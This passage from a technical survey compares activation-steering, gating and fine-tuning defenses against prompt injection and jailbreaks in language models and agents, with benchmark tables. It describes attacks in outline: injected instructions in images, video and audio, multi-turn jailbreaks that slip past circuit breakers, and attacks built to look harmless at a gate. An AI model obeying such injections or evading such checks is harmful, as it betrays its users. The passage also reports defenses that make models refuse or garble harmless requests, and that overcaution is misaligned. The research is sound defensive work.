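where $g(h)$ is 1 if the gate fires and 0 if it doesn't, and $e(h)$ is the edit.

If the gate doesn't fire on an attack, the attack reaches an undefended model. If it fires on a harmless request, the user gets a needless edit. The gate can also fire correctly and the model still obey the attacker, in which case the repair has failed to bind. The attack success rate $A$ combines missed attacks with repairs that didn't bind:

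$$A = (1-r)\,s_{\text{missed}} + r\,s_{\text{repaired}}$$

Here $r$ is the share of attacks that trigger the gate, and the two $s$ terms are the success rates of attacks the gate missed and of attacks that triggered a repair. Suppose the gate catches 95 percent of attacks, and attacks succeed 50 percent of the time when missed and 10 percent of the time when caught. Then 12 percent of all attacks succeed, and the gate caught nearly four fifths of those, so a better detector would hardly help this defense.

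### A condition vector that switches steering on

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, which makes a model refuse only certain kinds of request. It stores two vectors. The behavior vector $v$ pushes the model toward refusal, and the condition vector $c$ helps identify the prompts to refuse:

$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha\,v, \qquad s = \cos(h,\ \text{proj}_c\,h)$$

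The projection $\text{proj}_c\,h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and $s$ measures the size of that part relative to the whole. The function $f$ is 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other, and $\alpha$ is the dose. In the toy example, with $c = (1, 0)$, the hijacked activation (3, 4) has $s = 0.6$, while the harmless ones at (0.5, 4) and (1.2, 4) have 0.12 and 0.29, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

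To find $c$, Lee and colleagues paired 4,050 harmful prompts with harmless instructions and computed the direction along which the activations varied most. They then searched for the layer, threshold and comparison (above or below) that best separated the two groups. On the model Hermes 2 Pro, the chosen gate uses layer 7 and fires when $s$ is below 0.048. The table shows refusal rates on new prompts with and without CAST.

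| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without the gate, the same kind of steering made the models refuse harmless requests too. But the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as those used to build the gate, so the low false refusal rates are less impressive.

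When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on three models, all three scored zero on two mathematics benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problems fell on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal. That gate also fires when $s$ is low, so it may react to any text that differs from its harmless examples, even if the text is harmless.

The failure varies between models. Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, found that CAST stopped 92 to 99 percent of jailbreaks on three other models. Accuracy on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 84.7 to 24.7 percent on Gemma3-4B, but only from 91.3 to 87.0 percent on Qwen3-8B, and it hardly changed on Phi4-mini. Scores for following ordinary instructions, however, fell by 9 to 25 points on all three. A defender therefore needs to test a gate on kinds of harmless text that were not used to build it.

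A stricter gate makes fewer needless edits but misses more of its targets. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* used CAST to reduce toxic text and found that a strict gate often prevented steering, so stronger steering helped little in its tests. Once the gate fires, the edit stays on for the entire answer, which makes a false alarm more harmful. In the version that *C-ΔΘ* (2026) runs from the original code, the gate checks only during prefill, so it misses anything that first becomes detectable while the model is writing.

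Luo and colleagues propose a gate that uses only what a feed-forward part adds to the residual stream. It averages these outputs over the prompt, keeps the directions that vary most, and compares the result with averages for harmful and harmless prompts. On the same three models, this defense stopped 97 to 98 percent of jailbreaks and lowered the average score on four tests of legitimate use by about two points. Gemma3-4B kept a GSM8K score of 84.3 percent. Raising the dose on Qwen3-8B hardly affected performance on harmless tasks, because the gate seldom fired on them. The main attraction of an accurate gate is that the defender can choose a dose strong enough for difficult attacks without imposing it on everyone.

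### Scaling the dose to the input

*AdaSteer* (2025) varies the steering strength instead of switching steering on or off. It measures an input's position along two directions, one associated with refusal and the other with harmfulness, and computes a separate strength from each position. It then steers every layer at every token.

Scaling the dose makes errors near a boundary less abrupt. In the toy example, a rule could set the dose to the amount by which the hijack coordinate exceeds 1. The hijacked activation would receive a dose of 2, while the harmless one at (1.2, 4) would receive only 0.2. But an attack with a hijack coordinate of 1.2 would also receive 0.2, which might be too little to stop it.

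AdaSteer stopped an average of 86 to 92 percent of jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Jailbreak Antidote, which steers every request, averaged 70 and 77 percent on two of those models. The two methods were closer on harmless requests, where AdaSteer scored 98 and 91 percent and Jailbreak Antidote scored 91 and 92 percent. Like CAST, AdaSteer steers toward or away from refusal, so these results don't show that it could make an email assistant ignore an injected instruction and finish the summary.

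### Injections in images, video and sound

*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies gated steering to injections in other media. Its attacks add a block of text beside an image, a three-second clip of text to a video, or a spoken command to a recording. The user asks a question about the material, and the injected instruction tells the model to print a particular string instead of answering.

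The defense has three stages:

1. At an early layer, a probe decides whether the input contains an injection.
2. If it does, the defense steers one or more middle layers toward following the user's instruction while the model writes its answer.
3. At a late layer, another probe checks whether the model is still following the attacker. If so, a fixed refusal replaces the answer.

A single probe's direction can stop attacks but also damage the answer. ARGUS therefore trains several perpendicular probes and searches for the mixture of their directions that makes the user's correct answer most likely. It steers the first generated token with a fixed dose. For later tokens it calculates the smallest dose that moves the activation a set distance past the probe's boundary:

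$$\alpha = \max\left(0,\ \frac{w^\top h + b + \tau}{\|w\|^2}\right), \qquad h' = h - \alpha w$$

Here $w$ and $b$ define the boundary, and $\tau$ sets the margin beyond it. In the toy example, let $w = (1, 0)$, $b = -2$ and $\tau = 1$. The hijacked activation needs a dose of 2, which moves it from (3, 4) to (1, 4). An activation at or below 1 on the hijack coordinate needs no edit.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues tested image and video attacks on Qwen2-VL-7B and audio attacks on Kimi-Audio-7B, with 1,000 test samples for each medium.

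| Measure | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, undefended | 25.1% | 28.2% | 12.6% |
| Attack success, ARGUS without the final check | 4.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Attack success, full ARGUS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| User's question answered under attack, undefended | 30.9% | 25.4% | 45.6% |
| User's question answered under attack, ARGUS | 46.3% | 37.8% | 58.0% |
| User's question answered with no attack, with or without ARGUS | 49.6% | 37.6% | 65.7% |

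The defense adds only 3 to 6 milliseconds per sample. Fine-tuning the model to prefer the user's instruction was the strongest practical alternative, but it let through 1.4 to 2.3 percent of attacks and lowered accuracy on clean images to 40.7 percent.

The gate made no errors on the test set, so the results for clean inputs include no false alarms. Without the final check, 4.3 percent of image attacks succeeded even though the gate had fired on every one, so the edit itself failed in those cases. The final check stops nearly all of these attacks, but it does so by refusing to answer the user's question.

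The gate's perfect performance is less surprising than it sounds, because every test attack used the same phrase telling the model to ignore its other instructions and the same kind of printing task. The training attacks were different, which favors the method, but a subtle instruction in a busy document would be a harder test. The attackers also had no access to the models' internals, and the models answered questions rather than making a series of tool calls. Russinovich tried to adapt ARGUS's dosing rule to text agents but got no valid measurement.

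When its probe fires, ICON applies an attention mask that limits which earlier tokens the model can draw information from. The mask could cut off an injected instruction without steering the model toward refusal, but a badly placed one could also remove facts the user needs. Russinovich left ICON out of his tests because its code had not been released, so it is unknown whether ICON harms performance on benign inputs more or less than CounterSteer does.

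### A probe that triggers protective reasoning

A model can follow an injected instruction even when its activations clearly indicate the injection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a knowledge–action gap. Its defense, AGRI, detects the attack from the activations but makes the repair in text.

The probe reads one activation just before the model starts to respond and predicts whether the latest tool result contains an injection, not whether the model will obey it. Dong and colleagues trained it on 8 combinations of AgentDojo environment, system prompt and attack. Probes on eight models scored AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on 16 combinations where the environment, system prompt and attack were all new. The largest model had 2.8 trillion parameters, so the signal isn't limited to small models.

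To see why detection didn't lead to resistance, the researchers examined the model's reasoning in 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected an injection. Often the model never mentioned the risk, and in other cases it recognized the risk but took the unsafe action anyway. When it reasoned defensively, the attack failed 92.9 percent of the time.

AGRI is meant to produce that reasoning. If the probe's score exceeds 0.5, AGRI inserts a short passage about resisting injections at the start of the model's reasoning, then does so again on each of the next three turns. Dong and colleagues compared this with inserting the passage at every turn, which isolates the gate's effect because nothing else changes. Canesse and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for CAST, using one refusal vector for both the gated and ungated versions.

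Each cell in the table gives results with no defense, with the passage at every turn, and with AGRI's gate. Utility is the percentage of all harmless tasks completed.

| Model | Attack success: none / always / gated | Utility: none / always / gated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 3.6 / 2.9 | 65.6 / 54.3 / 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 / 2.3 / 3.2 | 50.7 / 29.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 / 2.7 / 3.0 | 93.8 / 82.6 / 88.2 |
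| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 92.4 / 82.4 / 89.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0 / 7.0 / 7.0 | 70.6 / 56.0 / 66.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 91.4 / 91.1 / 91.8 |

The gate recovers most of the utility lost to the constant passage, with almost no loss of protection. The attack tests came from the banking and travel environments, which were not used to train the probe. The harmless tasks came from all four environments, including the two used for training, so false alarms may be more common in unfamiliar settings than these utility figures indicate.

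### AGRI and CounterSteer on the same tasks

Russinovich ran both defenses on his 180 AgentDojo cases. Benign utility here is a percentage of what the undefended model completed.

| Model | Defense | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | AGRI | 41.5% | 6.2% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | CounterSteer | 48.3% | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | AGRI | 47.2% | 10.0% | 100% |
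| Qwen3-30B | CounterSteer | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |

AGRI stops more attacks on gpt-oss-20b and CounterSteer stops more on Qwen3-30B, but neither difference is reliable, because AGRI's attack success rate lies within the 95 percent confidence interval for CounterSteer's on both models. The difference in benign utility is larger on gpt-oss-20b, at 12.6 points. On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer's loss is about three tasks.

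The ranking can change because the two repairs depend on different properties of the model. CounterSteer's side effects depend on how well the model tolerates a large shift in its activations. The model can ignore the passage AGRI inserts, so AGRI's effect depends on how closely the model's actions follow its reasoning. When an attacker adapted to the defense, Russinovich often saw the probe fire and the model carry out the attack anyway. His probe for Qwen3-30B had an AUROC of 0.998, which suggests that many of the attacks that still succeeded on that model were also detected, but the model ignored the inserted passage.

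Unneeded advice can also use a lot of memory. On gpt-oss-20b, it led the model to reread material, and the context grew about tenfold. Four cases ran out of memory and dropped out of the results. With no attack present, AGRI changes a run only after a false alarm, so false alarms probably account for much of the lost utility. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if its threshold is badly placed, and Russinovich used the default of 0.5 on both models.

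His version of AGRI was also a port. Dong and colleagues had released only their probes, so he trained new ones and built the rest from the paper's description. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, gpt-oss-20b completed 66.8 percent of harmless tasks with AGRI and 70.6 percent without it, keeping about 95 percent of its utility. That figure can't directly replace the 78 percent in the table because the prompts and sampling differed. But it is high enough that CounterSteer's utility advantage on this model remains uncertain until someone compares CounterSteer with the original AGRI.

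### Attacks that resemble harmless requests at the gate

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that some attacks can escape a gate however well the repair works. The argument concerns gates that compare the activation at one layer with a reference for harmless requests, such as a direction or a subspace. The gate fires when

$$\text{align}(h, \mathcal{R}) < \tau$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the reference and $\tau$ is the threshold. If an attack produces an activation that aligns closely with $\mathcal{R}$, the gate doesn't fire. Repeating the check at every generated token doesn't help as long as the activations stay within the reference.

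Such an attack could still influence the model, because one activation contains only part of the model's information about its input. Suppose a gate checks the last token's activation at layer 10, and the hijack coordinate is normal. The injected instruction may still be present in the activations of earlier tokens, and attention in layer 15 can copy it to the last token. Mitra applies the same reasoning to AlphaSteer, the null-space edit of Sheng and colleagues. AlphaSteer has no separate switch, but its correction is close to zero for any activation in the benign subspace.

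The argument is sound as a conditional, almost by definition, but it doesn't establish that an attacker can write text that looks harmless at the gate and still hijacks the model. As an example, Mitra proposes a jailbreak in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer, so that the model appears to have agreed already. Whether this produces the required activations has to be tested.

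Mitra's experiments are no longer reliable evidence on this question. According to a notice added in November 2026, errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. These include the reported failure of gates against this jailbreak and the reported success of a proposed remedy, a probe that reads activations after the model has begun to answer. The unsupported figures still appear in the paper, which is otherwise unchanged.

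According to the notice, the theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments. That is true of the conditional statement, but the proof sketch uses the experimental claims as an example. The sketch also includes cases where an activation lies outside the reference and the correction points the wrong way, which are failures of the repair rather than of the gate to fire. A defender could make the attack harder with a gate that reads several layers, since the text would then have to look harmless at all of them. Mitra's argument doesn't cover that kind of gate.

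## Training circuit breakers into the weights

Gates and steering require the serving system to read or change activations during every request. A developer can instead fine-tune the model beforehand so that its weights produce safer activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) did this for harmful output in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their model needs no hook (code that intercepts activations during a forward pass), gate or clean run at run time, but the change affects how it processes all text, including text from trusted users.

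### Rerouting harmful states

Zou and colleagues call their technique representation rerouting. It uses one collection of harmful text and another of ordinary conversations. The original model stays frozen while a copy learns through LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that training can adjust without touching the rest. Each training step works like this:

1. Run a batch from both collections through the frozen model and the copy.
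2. On the harmful text, penalize the copy if its activations point in the same direction as the original's.
3. On the ordinary text, penalize the copy if its activations differ from the original's.
4. Add the two penalties, with weights that change during training, and update the adapters.

If $h$ is the original model's activation and $h'$ the copy's, the two penalties are

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|h - h'\|$$

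Suppose the toy activation (3, 4) now comes from harmful text. Moving it to (1, 4), which counted as a full repair for several steering methods, would leave a cosine of 0.92 and almost the whole penalty. Moving it to (4, −3) makes the cosine zero, and because of the maximum in the formula, turning the copy's activation further doesn't lower the penalty. Rerouting therefore makes the harmful state useless for continuing the harmful text rather than restoring a normal state, and the model often produces a refusal or nonsense.

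The balance between the penalties shifts over $T$ training steps. At step $t$,

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ and applied the rerouting penalty at layers 10 and 20. Training ran for 150 steps and took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The weights on rerouting and retention start at about 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 each, so training first disrupts the harmful states and then places increasing weight on protecting ordinary ones.

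Llama-3 normally refuses before it reaches a harmful state, so there is nothing to reroute. Zou and colleagues therefore kept harmful replies in the training data but deleted the requests that led to them. They also added refusals to the collection of ordinary examples. Without those refusals, the model resisted more attacks but lost some of its general ability.

### The 2024 results

The original tests covered direct harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which the researchers had used in training. The scores in the table are percentages, except for MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10.

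| Measure | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Harmful requests answered, no attack | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Six knowledge and reasoning tests, average | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

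These results were strong for the time. By comparison, a Mistral model trained against one specific attack still answered 31.7 percent of harmful requests on average and scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. Circuit breakers did make Llama-3 slightly worse for ordinary users, since its refusals nearly tripled.

Detection alone provided much of the same protection. Zou and colleagues trained a small neural-network probe on the same data and stopped the model whenever the probe flagged a generated token. They set its threshold so that it refused about as many ordinary requests as the circuit breakers did. Across five of the test conditions, the probe let through 14.3 percent on Mistral and 6.8 percent on Llama-3, compared with 11.2 and 3.1 percent for circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the probe, so these results probably overstate the probe's protection.

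The agent tests used 100 harmful requests that called for a tool, such as sending someone a fraudulent message about a lottery prize. With extra training data on tool calls, circuit breakers cut the share of these requests that Llama-3 carried out from 58 to 8 percent. When the test forced the model to begin its reply with the name of the tool, the share fell from 82 to 14 percent. A safety prompt lowered the 82 percent only to 78. With circuit breakers, the model's score on a standard test of legitimate tool calls rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

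In all these agent tests, the user requested the harmful action, so the tests provide little evidence about prompt injection. Zou and colleagues state that their method targets content a model should never produce. Sending an email isn't harmful in that sense, and rerouting the states that precede it would stop the attack by removing the agent's ability to send email.

### Later tests of circuit breakers

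The strongest claims for circuit breakers soon failed a retest. In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* tested the two released models against attacks on the input embeddings, the vectors a model first turns its tokens into. It reported a 100 percent success rate on both models, compared with the original paper's 15.7 percent on Mistral and 9.6 percent on Llama-3.

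Embedding attacks also reached 100 percent success on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness is not specific to this defense. An attacker needs access to the model's weights to set embeddings directly, so the result is mainly relevant to open-weight models. It shows that the original evaluation badly underestimated a strong attacker, but not that attacks written in ordinary text succeed as often.

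Circuit breakers also gave little protection in a test of jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of ordinary conversation. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) automated these attacks. The Llama-3 model with circuit breakers failed in 54.2 percent of them, only slightly less often than the original model. The figure is approximate because a language model scored the attempts and did not always apply the researchers' definition of success. The researchers checked five successful conversations by hand.

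Those five conversations suggest why the defense fails. A probe trained on single-turn examples separated harmful from benign text with 99.9 percent accuracy. But as the conversations went on, it classified less and less of the model's final harmful reply as harmful, until the reply looked more benign than harmful. Circuit breakers reroute states that resemble the harmful training examples, so a harmful reply that the model represents as benign doesn't trigger them. Mitra's argument about gates assumed that such attacks exist, and these conversations are an example, though against a trained defense instead of a gate.

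Recent tests also suggest that circuit breakers harm responses to harmless requests more than earlier tests showed. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often defended models answer harmless prompts with gibberish. With circuit breakers, Llama-3 did so in 77 percent of cases and Mistral in 22.1 percent. A test that counts only refusals would miss these failures, because gibberish contains no refusal.

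The gap between 77 percent and the original 6.2 percent probably comes mostly from the prompts. Zou and colleagues used everyday requests from real users and counted unusually improbable text as a refusal. Wertheizer and colleagues used OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Someone asking about medication or computer security could therefore get nonsense, though users who avoid sensitive subjects may notice little.

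Wertheizer and colleagues tested a rival method, which pushes a model's activations on harmful prompts away from those of a different, frozen model. Used alone at full strength, this push also garbled harmless answers. They had to add further penalties to keep ordinary activations and outputs from changing, after which they measured no gibberish. Garbling therefore seems to be a general risk of pushing activations away from something without specifying well enough what should stay the same.

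### Repairing the heads behind one jailbreak

A more selective repair would change only the components that a particular attack exploits. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, tried this on a jailbreak that works by changing the tense of a request. Their method has three stages:

1. Compare successful and failed attacks to find attention heads that matter only when the attack succeeds.
2. Freeze the model and learn a scaling factor for each number these heads output, so that the model refuses the attack.
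3. Fine-tune the whole model on refusals with the scaling in place, then remove the scaling.

For a head with output $H$ and scaling factors $s$, the second stage computes

$$H' = H \odot s$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number. If a head outputs (2, 4) and the factors are (0.1, 1), the result is (0.2, 4). The third stage makes the model learn to refuse while the vulnerable route is suppressed, in the hope that it will rely on another route after the scaling is gone.

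On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 42 percent of the time without the defense. Switching the heads off reduced the success rate to 29 percent, scaling them reduced it to 13 percent, and the full method reduced it to 8 percent. The last stage also protects general ability: on Gemma-2-9B, scaling alone lowered the MMLU score from 72.2 to 50.3 percent, while the full method kept it at 72.2. When Park and colleagues repeated their search for vulnerable heads on the repaired Llama, they found only one of the original eleven.

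They also trained circuit breakers on the same four models. Each cell in the table gives the results with no defense, with circuit breakers, and with ASGuard. The last column uses the hard subset of OR-Bench.

| Model | Attacks succeeding (%) | Harmless but alarming requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 / 0 / 8 | 28.9 / 84.8 / 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 / 47 / 8 | 12.9 / 13.1 / 70.5 |
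| Gemma-2-9B | 38 / 36 / 19 | 70.5 / 71.1 / 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 / 20 / 9 | 43.5 / 43.1 / 69.2 |

Circuit breakers stopped every attack on Llama but made the model refuse most of these harmless requests. On the other three models, they stopped few attacks and caused few refusals. Park and colleagues configured this baseline themselves, so stronger settings might have stopped more attacks there, presumably with a similar rise in refusals of harmless requests.

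ASGuard worked on all four models, and Park and colleagues consider it the best overall balance. That is hard to accept for an assistant that often handles sensitive subjects, because of the increase in refusals, which was more than fivefold on Qwen. Finding the right heads evidently didn't confine the effect to one jailbreak. This also had a benefit, since the repaired Llama resisted attacks it had not trained on. The success rate fell from 15 to 1 percent for optimized suffixes and from 30 to 15 percent for a jailbreak called LogiBreak.

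### Training on the clean run

All these methods teach a model to stop or refuse, which doesn't help an assistant that should ignore one sentence and finish a summary. Activation consistency training is better suited to that. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, use pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an attack added. Training changes the weights until the attacked prompt produces nearly the same activations as the clean one:

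$$L = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\|h_{\ell,t}(\text{attacked}) - h^{0}_{\ell,t}(\text{clean})\big\|^2$$

Here $h^0$ comes from the original model, and the sums run over every layer $\ell$ and a few token positions $t$. If the clean activation is (1, 4) and the attacked one is (3, 4), the loss is 4. It falls to zero when the attacked prompt also gives (1, 4).

This is close to activation patching, except that the model learns to produce the clean activation itself instead of having it copied in. Shah and colleagues compute the clean activations once and store them for training, and the deployed model does not need them.

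The two prompts can differ in length because the loss covers only the tokens they share at the end, usually about six. These tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn, so they are the same whatever the prompt contains. To limit damage to ordinary use, Shah and colleagues add the same loss on harmless prompts, where it penalizes any change.

They trained separate versions of five reasoning models against injections and against jailbreaks. The injection versions used 500 attacked pairs and 500 harmless prompts, and the jailbreak versions used about 100 of each. For the adaptive tests, they trained a new attacker model against each defended model. The attacker had 8 attempts at each injection and 40 at each jailbreak, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. All figures are percentages before and after training, and the MMLU scores are for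 the injection versions.

| Model | Fixed injections (SEP benchmark) | Adaptive injections | Adaptive jailbreaks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.6 → 2.3 | 100 → 63.0 | 100 → 14 | 60.9 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 → 2.7 | 96.3 → 59.3 | 100 → 0 | 80.3 → 76.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 96.5 → 31.7 | 90.9 → 49.5 | 97 → 0 | 75.9 → 73.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.2 → 21.7 | 100 → 37.0 | 94 → 1 | 83.1 → 74.9 |
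| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.6 → 3.5 | 100 → 96.3 | 88 → 33 | 69.6 → 67.8 |

Jailbreaks almost never succeeded on three models, but adaptive injections succeeded in more than a third of cases on every model. They succeeded in nearly all cases on Gemma, which had looked well protected against fixed attacks. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since an injection only had to make the model start its answer with a particular word. Resisting injections may also be harder to learn, because the model can give the same refusal to any jailbreak but has to finish a different task for each injected prompt.

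Shah and colleagues compared this method with training the model to reproduce the reasoning and answers it gives to clean prompts. On gpt-oss-20b, fewer fixed attacks succeeded against the output-based method on all three injection benchmarks, but more adaptive attacks did (57.4 percent, compared with 37.0 percent).

However, the activation method seriously degraded gpt-oss-20b's performance. MMLU fell by 8 points, and accuracy on a set of clean classification tasks fell from 88.8 to 72.1 percent. Under the adaptive attack, the model completed the user's task without obeying the injection at least once in eight attempts in only 39.8 percent of cases, compared with 68.5 percent for the output-based method. These figures imply that in at least 23 percent of cases it did neither task in any of the eight attempts. A small language model judged task completion, so the exact numbers are uncertain,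 but some of the apparent security clearly comes from answers that are useless to the user.

Each of these tests involved a single request with the attack inside its data. Shah and colleagues did not test agents that call tools over several steps, or attackers with direct access to the weights.

### A steering direction from the trained model

Comparing a model before and after consistency training gives another way to find a steering direction. For the jailbreak versions, Shah and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's on the same attacked prompts, at the same final tokens, and averaged the differences at each layer:

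$$d_\ell = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(h_\ell^{\text{trained}} - h_\ell^{\text{original}})}{\|\operatorname{mean}(h_\ell^{\text{trained}} - h_\ell^{\text{original}})\|}$$

They then tested the direction by adding and subtracting it, much as Russinovich tests his candidates. On Qwen3-8B at a dose of 10, adding it made the original model refuse every jailbreak, and subtracting it from the trained model cut refusals from about 96 to 1.2 percent. Much of the change from training was therefore a shift along one direction per layer.

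The recovered direction is a less precise defense than the training that produced it. At that dose, the original model also refused 20.7 percent of harmless prompts. Half the dose caused no false refusals but stopped only 61.2 percent of jailbreaks. On Qwen3-1.7B, a dose strong enough to stop 99 percent of jailbreaks made the model refuse 56.1 percent of harmless prompts. The other three models showed only partial effects, and strong doses often produced empty or broken answers.

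The trained models also resisted misleading reasoning. Shah and colleagues replaced each jailbreak-trained model's reasoning with text from the undefended model that contained a decision to comply. The jailbreak-trained models still refused at least 98 percent of the time, while most models trained on outputs complied. The decision to refuse seems to be in place before the reasoning begins. Shah and colleagues tested only jailbreaks here, so the result doesn't show whether the same holds for argument hijacks, which reach the final tool call through the model's own reasoning.

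### SecAlign and CounterSteer on the same tasks

SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to the same injected prompt, one that completes the user's task and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Unlike circuit breakers, SecAlign teaches the model which instruction to follow and doesn't require the injected task to be harmful.

Russinovich fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b this way and ran it on his 180 AgentDojo cases. Attacks succeeded in 62 cases with no defense, 32 with CachePrune, 12 with CounterSteer and 9 with SecAlign. The last two counts are not significantly different (p = 0.45). Every attack that got past CounterSteer or SecAlign was in a task with delegated authority, so fine-tuning did not solve that problem either. These runs used the 768-token budget, which makes all the counts too low but affects the ranking less. In a separate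 run with the larger budget, SecAlign kept 90.4 percent of the original model's benign utility, about the same as CounterSteer.

SecAlign did better than CounterSteer on attacks hidden in tool logs. It let through none of 91 tool hijacks and none of 70 argument hijacks, while CounterSteer let through 1.3 percent of tool hijacks and 4.5 percent of argument hijacks. The argument-hijack test reused attack templates from training, which helps both methods. SecAlign also did better on argument hijacks under an adaptive search. The difference may arise because CounterSteer edits only the tool result, while fine-tuning can change how the model treats an injected sentence after quoting it in its own reasoning.

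SecAlign's performance depends heavily on its training. When Shah and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, 21 to 57 percent of fixed injections still succeeded, depending on the benchmark, compared with less than 3 percent for consistency training. They caution that SecAlign's developers did not design it for reasoning models. But gpt-oss-20b is also a reasoning model, so the training data and settings probably explain much of the gap. Russinovich trained SecAlign on attacks resembling his tests, whereas Shah and colleagues used 500 general instruction-following examples. Neither paper tests consistency training on AgentDojo, so it is unknown whether it would match SecAlign or CounterSteer on agent tasks.

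## Counting false positives and lost ability

How much a defense appears to damage a model depends on which harmless requests the tester tries. Circuit breakers, for example, seemed to do almost no damage on everyday requests, but they often made Llama-3 respond with gibberish to harmless questions about alarming subjects. A useful test therefore has to include the harmless requests that a defense is most likely to mistake for attacks.

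### What a test should hold constant

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) distinguishes three things steering should leave unchanged. The first is general ability, such as fluency and knowledge. The second is behavior closely related to the behavior being steered. For example, a defense against jailbreaks should still let the model answer harmless questions about dangerous subjects. The third is that same related behavior when the input is unusual or hostile. Of the 12 earlier works on steering reviewed in the paper, eight tested general ability, two tested related behavior at least in part, and none tested the third.

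Most of those general tests detect false positives poorly. MMLU is the usual choice, and few of its questions resemble an attack, so a gate may never trigger on them. CounterSteer edits them only if they are inside a tool result. An unchanged score can therefore mean either that the edit is harmless or that it never happened.

The total number of completed tasks can also understate lost ability, because new successes offset some of the failures. On the AgentDyn benchmark, gpt-oss-20b completed about 90 percent as many tasks with CounterSteer as without it, but Russinovich found that it solved only about 83 percent of the particular tasks it had solved before. Which tasks the model solves varies partly by chance from run to run, so the fairest comparison is with a second undefended run.

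Small benchmarks also make losses hard to measure. If a defense spoils none of 56 harmless tasks, roughly the number in Russinovich's AgentDojo set, it could still spoil about 5 percent of harmless tasks overall.

### Harmless requests that resemble a known attack

PatchBench, which Canesse and colleagues released in October 2026, tests the second of these levels, related behavior. (They call steering "activation patching", although none of the methods they tested copies activations from another run.) They started from confirmed failures, because a defense has nothing to repair when the model already refuses a prompt. They took 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets, discarded duplicates and unsuitable prompts, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. An automatic classifier, WildGuard, found 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. A language model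 then ranked each model's answers by how harmful they were, and the researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50.

The evaluation, PatchBench-Local, surrounds each failure with 29 new prompts, which another language model writes:

- **Harmful variants (19).** These are ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, and versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling.
- **Structural neighbors (5).** These keep the form of the request but give it a harmless purpose.
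- **Word neighbors (5).** These use the harmful words in a harmless question.

One of the failures is a request for five ways to silence a pistol with everyday materials. A structural neighbor might be a request for five ways to silence a squeaky door with everyday materials, and a word neighbor might be a question about when pistol silencers were invented.

The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts, including the original failure and its variants, that the model refuses. The preservation score is the percentage of harmless neighbors that it does not refuse. Canesse and colleagues tested AlphaSteer, AdaSteer, CAST and a version of CAST that has no gate and steers every request toward refusal. Each cell gives the correction score, then the preservation score.

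| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 / 98.8 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 40.1 / 98.6 |
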